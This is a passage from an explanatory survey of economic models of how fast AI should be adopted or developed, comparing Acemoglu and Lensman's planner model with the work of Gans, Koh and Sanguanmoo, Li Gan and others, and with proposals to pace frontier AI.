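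No government or regulator appears to have cited the model in an official document. The closest thing to official use is a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) cites the model as one of several studies of the trade-off between technological benefits and social risks, but he addresses a different question and stresses that the views are his own. His paper is still relevant to sector-by-sector taxes because, in his example with two linked sectors, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if applied in one sector but worse off if applied in the other, since it changes prices and investment in both. Acemoglu and Lensman's sectors have no such links, so a regulator in their model can tax each one without affecting the rest.

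### Slower adoption and slower development

In their introduction, Acemoglu and Lensman note calls to slow "the development and adoption of AI technologies", citing the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. The letter proposed a halt to training, which is part of development, and the paper's model can't represent development.

The main proposals of 2026 also concern development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In August 2026, it set out four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*:

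- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of each company's computing power for serving outside customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on the risk each company may create, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors

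Some of these measures could speed up adoption. A company that must devote 70% of its computing power to customers has a reason to find more of them, and one version of the pause would let companies use their computing power only to serve customers. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, explicitly aims for faster adoption. If automated AI research became too dangerous, the institute would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI or to safety work. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner might instead leave development alone and hold back use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which cites both their model and the proposals from Amodei and the AI Futures Project, also treats the model as a study of adoption and the proposals as limits on development.

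In the model's calculations, the planner does better when the new technology develops faster. For a sector with δ = 3, using the old technology forever is worth 50 in present value. The option to switch at the best time adds about 14 if the new technology grows at 2.6% and about 340 if it grows at 3.8%, even though the planner waits until year 48 in the faster case. A technology that nobody uses does no harm in the model, so the planner can let it improve and adopt it when the risk is low enough. An argument for slowing development has to rest on a danger that the model leaves out, such as a developer losing control of a system before selling it.

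Amodei also disagrees with how the model treats risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society cannot change the probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

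## Does the case for slow adoption survive other assumptions?

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can wait because it learns how likely a disaster is as time passes, however widely the technology is used. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes this assumption in a 2025 article in *Economic Policy*. He argues that if people discover harms only by using AI, slower adoption also delays the discovery.

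### Learning by doing

In Gans's two-period model, a planner decides in each period what share of the economy uses AI. Using AI brings a benefit, b, but if AI is harmful, using it also does damage, d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The planner therefore learns nothing if no one uses AI, and is certain to find out whether it is harmful if the whole economy does.

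Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and μ is 40%, and the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in that period, so a planner who could learn nothing from it would stay out. But here the planner learns from full adoption whether AI is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless, in which case the planner keeps it and gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise the planner drops it and gets 0. With a discount factor, β, of 0.9, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 today. Adopting is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34 in all, compared with 0 for staying out.

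In general, the planner should adopt if

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

which is about 49% here, compared with 33% for a planner who can't learn. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the cut-off to 90%. The payoffs in his own proof lead to the plus sign, and adopting at a belief of 90% would lose 1.61.

Small trials do badly in this model. In the example, a trial covering less than 25% of the economy is a pure loss, because even if it found no harm, the planner would not be confident enough to go ahead. Above 25%, a trial's value rises steadily with its size, so the best choice is either full adoption or none. This follows from the assumption that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of users. If a trial in 5% of the economy were certain to reveal any harm, it would be worth 0.53, more than full adoption. Learning by doing therefore favours fast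 adoption only if finding the harm requires wide use.

Whether adoption can be reversed matters just as much. If no one can stop using AI after starting, the planner in the example should not adopt it at all, because every level of adoption has a negative expected payoff. A small trial has a small expected loss but provides too little information to change the next decision, and the best trial above 25% adoption has an expected loss of 0.09. If adopters have a 50% chance of being unable to stop, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the planner roughly breaks even by adopting AI in 72% of the economy.

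Gans compares learning by doing with learning by waiting, for both reversible and irreversible adoption. He calls planners optimistic if they would adopt without learning anything, which here means they put the chance of harm below 33%. The last two columns give the best first-period adoption for an optimist and a pessimist, with the other numbers unchanged. The results for learning by waiting are based on a 50% chance that one period reveals any harm.

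| How the planner learns | Reversible? | Gans's result for first-period adoption | If μ = 30% | If μ = 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | Either | Baseline | 100% | 0% |
| By doing | Yes | Faster | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | No | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists | 59% | 46% |
| By waiting | Yes | No change | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists | 0% | 0% |

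Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closest to the last row, where learning requires use but adoption is irreversible. In that case, the best choice is somewhere in the middle, and an optimist should still hold back. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, states too broadly that if only real-world use can reveal harms, "there is no reason to delay and a new reason to accelerate". In Gans's model, that is true only when adoption is reversible.

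The two models also differ in when harm begins. In Gans's model, a harmful technology does damage from the first day, though the planner may not notice, while in Acemoglu and Lensman's it does none until the disaster. Wide use can reveal damage that is already happening, but it reveals less about a future disaster unless there are early signs.

### How harms come to light

Gans accepts that testing before release works for drugs, medical treatments and building materials, which behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory. He expects testing to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, generative AI can discourage students and make their work harder to assess, but over the years it may also give them personal tuition. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but have broader effects once millions of people use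 it.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper commentary, uses leaded petrol and Freon, both invented by Thomas Midgley, as its historical examples. Leaded petrol caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both. The Freon case doesn't clearly favour learning by doing, because chemists predicted the ozone damage in 1974 from laboratory results and calculations, 11 years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. By 1974, though, people had already used such chemicals for decades.

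In the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman thank Gans for comments but keep their assumption, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption. In their conclusion, they allow that early adoption might teach society about misuse in general, or a particular sector how to use the technology safely. This could justify experiments in a few sectors, a possibility they leave to future work.

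Their numerical example suggests that such experiments could be very valuable. Suppose every sector has damages of three times its output (δ = 3). Finding out on the first day whether a disaster was coming would be worth 3.4 years of initial output per sector if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and about 20 years at 3.8%. The expected losses from a one-year trial in 1% of sectors would be about 0.3% of that gain. The trial would therefore be worthwhile even if it had only a 1% chance of revealing whether a disaster was coming, provided it did not make one more likely.

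Gans reaches a similar conclusion in his commentary. He recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, along with reforms that make AI adoption easier to reverse. His advice is more cautious than the all-or-nothing result in his model and is compatible with slow adoption in most of the economy.

### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

*Technology Speed Limits*, by MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology, through development or deployment, and can never scale it back. Scaling up and waiting both produce information, and some information may require both, such as evidence of a side effect that appears only after years of wide use. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to go ahead, because it ignores some of the harm or receives an outsized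 share of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as it learns more. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely and pays no tax. For example, a regulator might allow a medical AI system in 10% of hospitals this year and raise the cap to 30% next year if the results are good. If the firm privately sees signs of trouble, it can stay at 5%.

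The regulator can't know what the firm will learn or how far the firm's interests differ from society's, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by its worst case. With the speed limit, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology using only its own information, and no other policy can guarantee more. Because the firm is more eager than society to use the technology, any news that makes the firm stay below the limit would make society want to hold back too. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through.

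Taxes can do much worse by this standard. Using an earlier model, Koh and Sanguanmoo found in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that a constant-rate tax can lead to unlimited losses in the worst case. The firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue at every stage, even though society would want it to stop. They consider this likely when harms are rare and extreme, since each stage without a catastrophe makes the firm a little more confident. Beliefs follow the same pattern in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but the regulator shares them and can adjust the tax to match.

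The guarantee doesn't settle how strict the cap should be. A regulator who expects to learn by waiting would set it low, and one who expects to learn mainly from use would set it higher, so the disagreement with Gans remains. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate where to set the cap, how to enforce it and who decides.

In their June 2026 version, they write that the 2023 call to pause AI training "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from continued scaling. The lack of harm is weak evidence, because Acemoglu and Lensman's starting values imply a 97% chance of getting through those three years without a disaster. Doing so lowers the believed probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 18%. What people learned from scaling is a better argument, since a pause might have delayed it.

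### Rival nations and risky regulators

Tyler Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, welcomed the working paper in a blog post. He listed three considerations that strengthen the case for speed: learning from selective early adoption, rival nations with "less aligned" values and less reliable safety procedures, and the risk that a central regulator makes AI more dangerous. A regulator might, for example, push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

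Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no rival nations. In their example with 3.8% growth, a rival that had adopted the technology everywhere would produce about 56% more in year 30 than a country on the planner's path, if no disaster had occurred. But the slower country would still have access to the improved technology and could learn from the rival's mistakes. Its caution would protect it less against harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks.

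Rivalry is a more direct problem for slowing development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not Joshua Gans), models three competing AI companies. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch this to 69 months. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the reduction in risk is lost. These results come from an illustrative scenario, but they support Cowen's worry about acting alone. They also suggest a different remedy, a rule that binds everyone.

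Cowen's concern about regulators falls outside Acemoglu and Lensman's model because policy in the model can't change the probability of disaster. It is also uncertain whether open-source development is riskier. In Li Gan's model, companies that published all their findings immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. He notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

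### Extinction and discounting

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studies an AI that raises growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's summary of his work, the best amount of AI use depends crucially on how risk-averse people are and on whether the value of consumption has an upper limit.

In a standard formula with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the value of consuming c is a constant minus 1/c, so it has an upper limit. Doubling consumption provides half of the value that unlimited growth would add, and a tenfold increase provides 90%. Extremely fast growth is therefore worth little more than fairly fast growth, but extinction would still eliminate all future consumption. A planner with these preferences would accept much less risk of extinction in exchange for growth than one who valued every extra unit of consumption equally. Acemoglu and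 Lensman agree that risk aversion and the form of the damages matter greatly, and leave both to future work.

James Broughel objects to the framework itself in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*. He places the model in the tradition of the mathematician Frank Ramsey, which economists also use to price carbon emissions, and writes that this tradition stands on "shaky scientific ground". The comparison is loose, since a Ramsey model is about how much to save and Acemoglu and Lensman's economy has no saving. But both models discount the future, and the discount rate has a large effect in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

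If the discount rate is 5% instead of 4%, full adoption comes in year 36 for a technology that grows at 2.6% and in year 32 for one that grows at 3.8%. Adoption of the faster-growing technology is now further along throughout, so the paper's most surprising result, that faster growth calls for slower adoption, no longer holds in its own example. Adoption is still slow at both growth rates. Someone who thinks future harms should count almost as much as present ones can't use the model, because it requires a discount rate above the growth rate, and a discount rate of 1% would be below both.

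### Time for safety research

Delay could also give people time to make AI safer, a benefit Acemoglu and Lensman leave out. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that their result would still hold if a harmful technology could become safe over time, as long as making it safe did not get easier at larger scales. The speed limit would then allow for the time safety work needs.

Li Gan quantifies this benefit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He considers a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. In one policy, the company uses all of its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development path 12 months late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development work needs an eighth of the total instead of half. The company uses the rest for safety research, and customers get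 no computing power until month 30.

In his scenario, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. The 8% assumes that safety research is 69% as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest productivity at which this policy keeps the monthly risk below its limit. If productivity is below 57%, no policy can meet both that limit and the 12-month deadline.

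These figures depend on inputs that no one has measured. Li Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a regime of outside risk assessments cuts the danger to 40%, as in that example. He calls these inputs judgments rather than estimates, and the 75% is far above the medians in surveys of AI researchers.

The benefit also depends on what the company does during the delay. In his model, safety knowledge would grow at half the usual speed if the company stopped all research and gave its computing power to customers, and at 2.7 times the usual speed if everything went to safety research. Slower adoption could therefore help by freeing computing power, but only if companies used that power for safety.

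Governments can make some preparations without delaying adoption. Joshua Gans suggests that they invest early in cybersecurity, education and tools against misinformation, so that any harms do less damage when they appear. In his model with reversible adoption and learning by doing, such investment also weakens the argument for adopting quickly, because finding the harm early prevents less damage.
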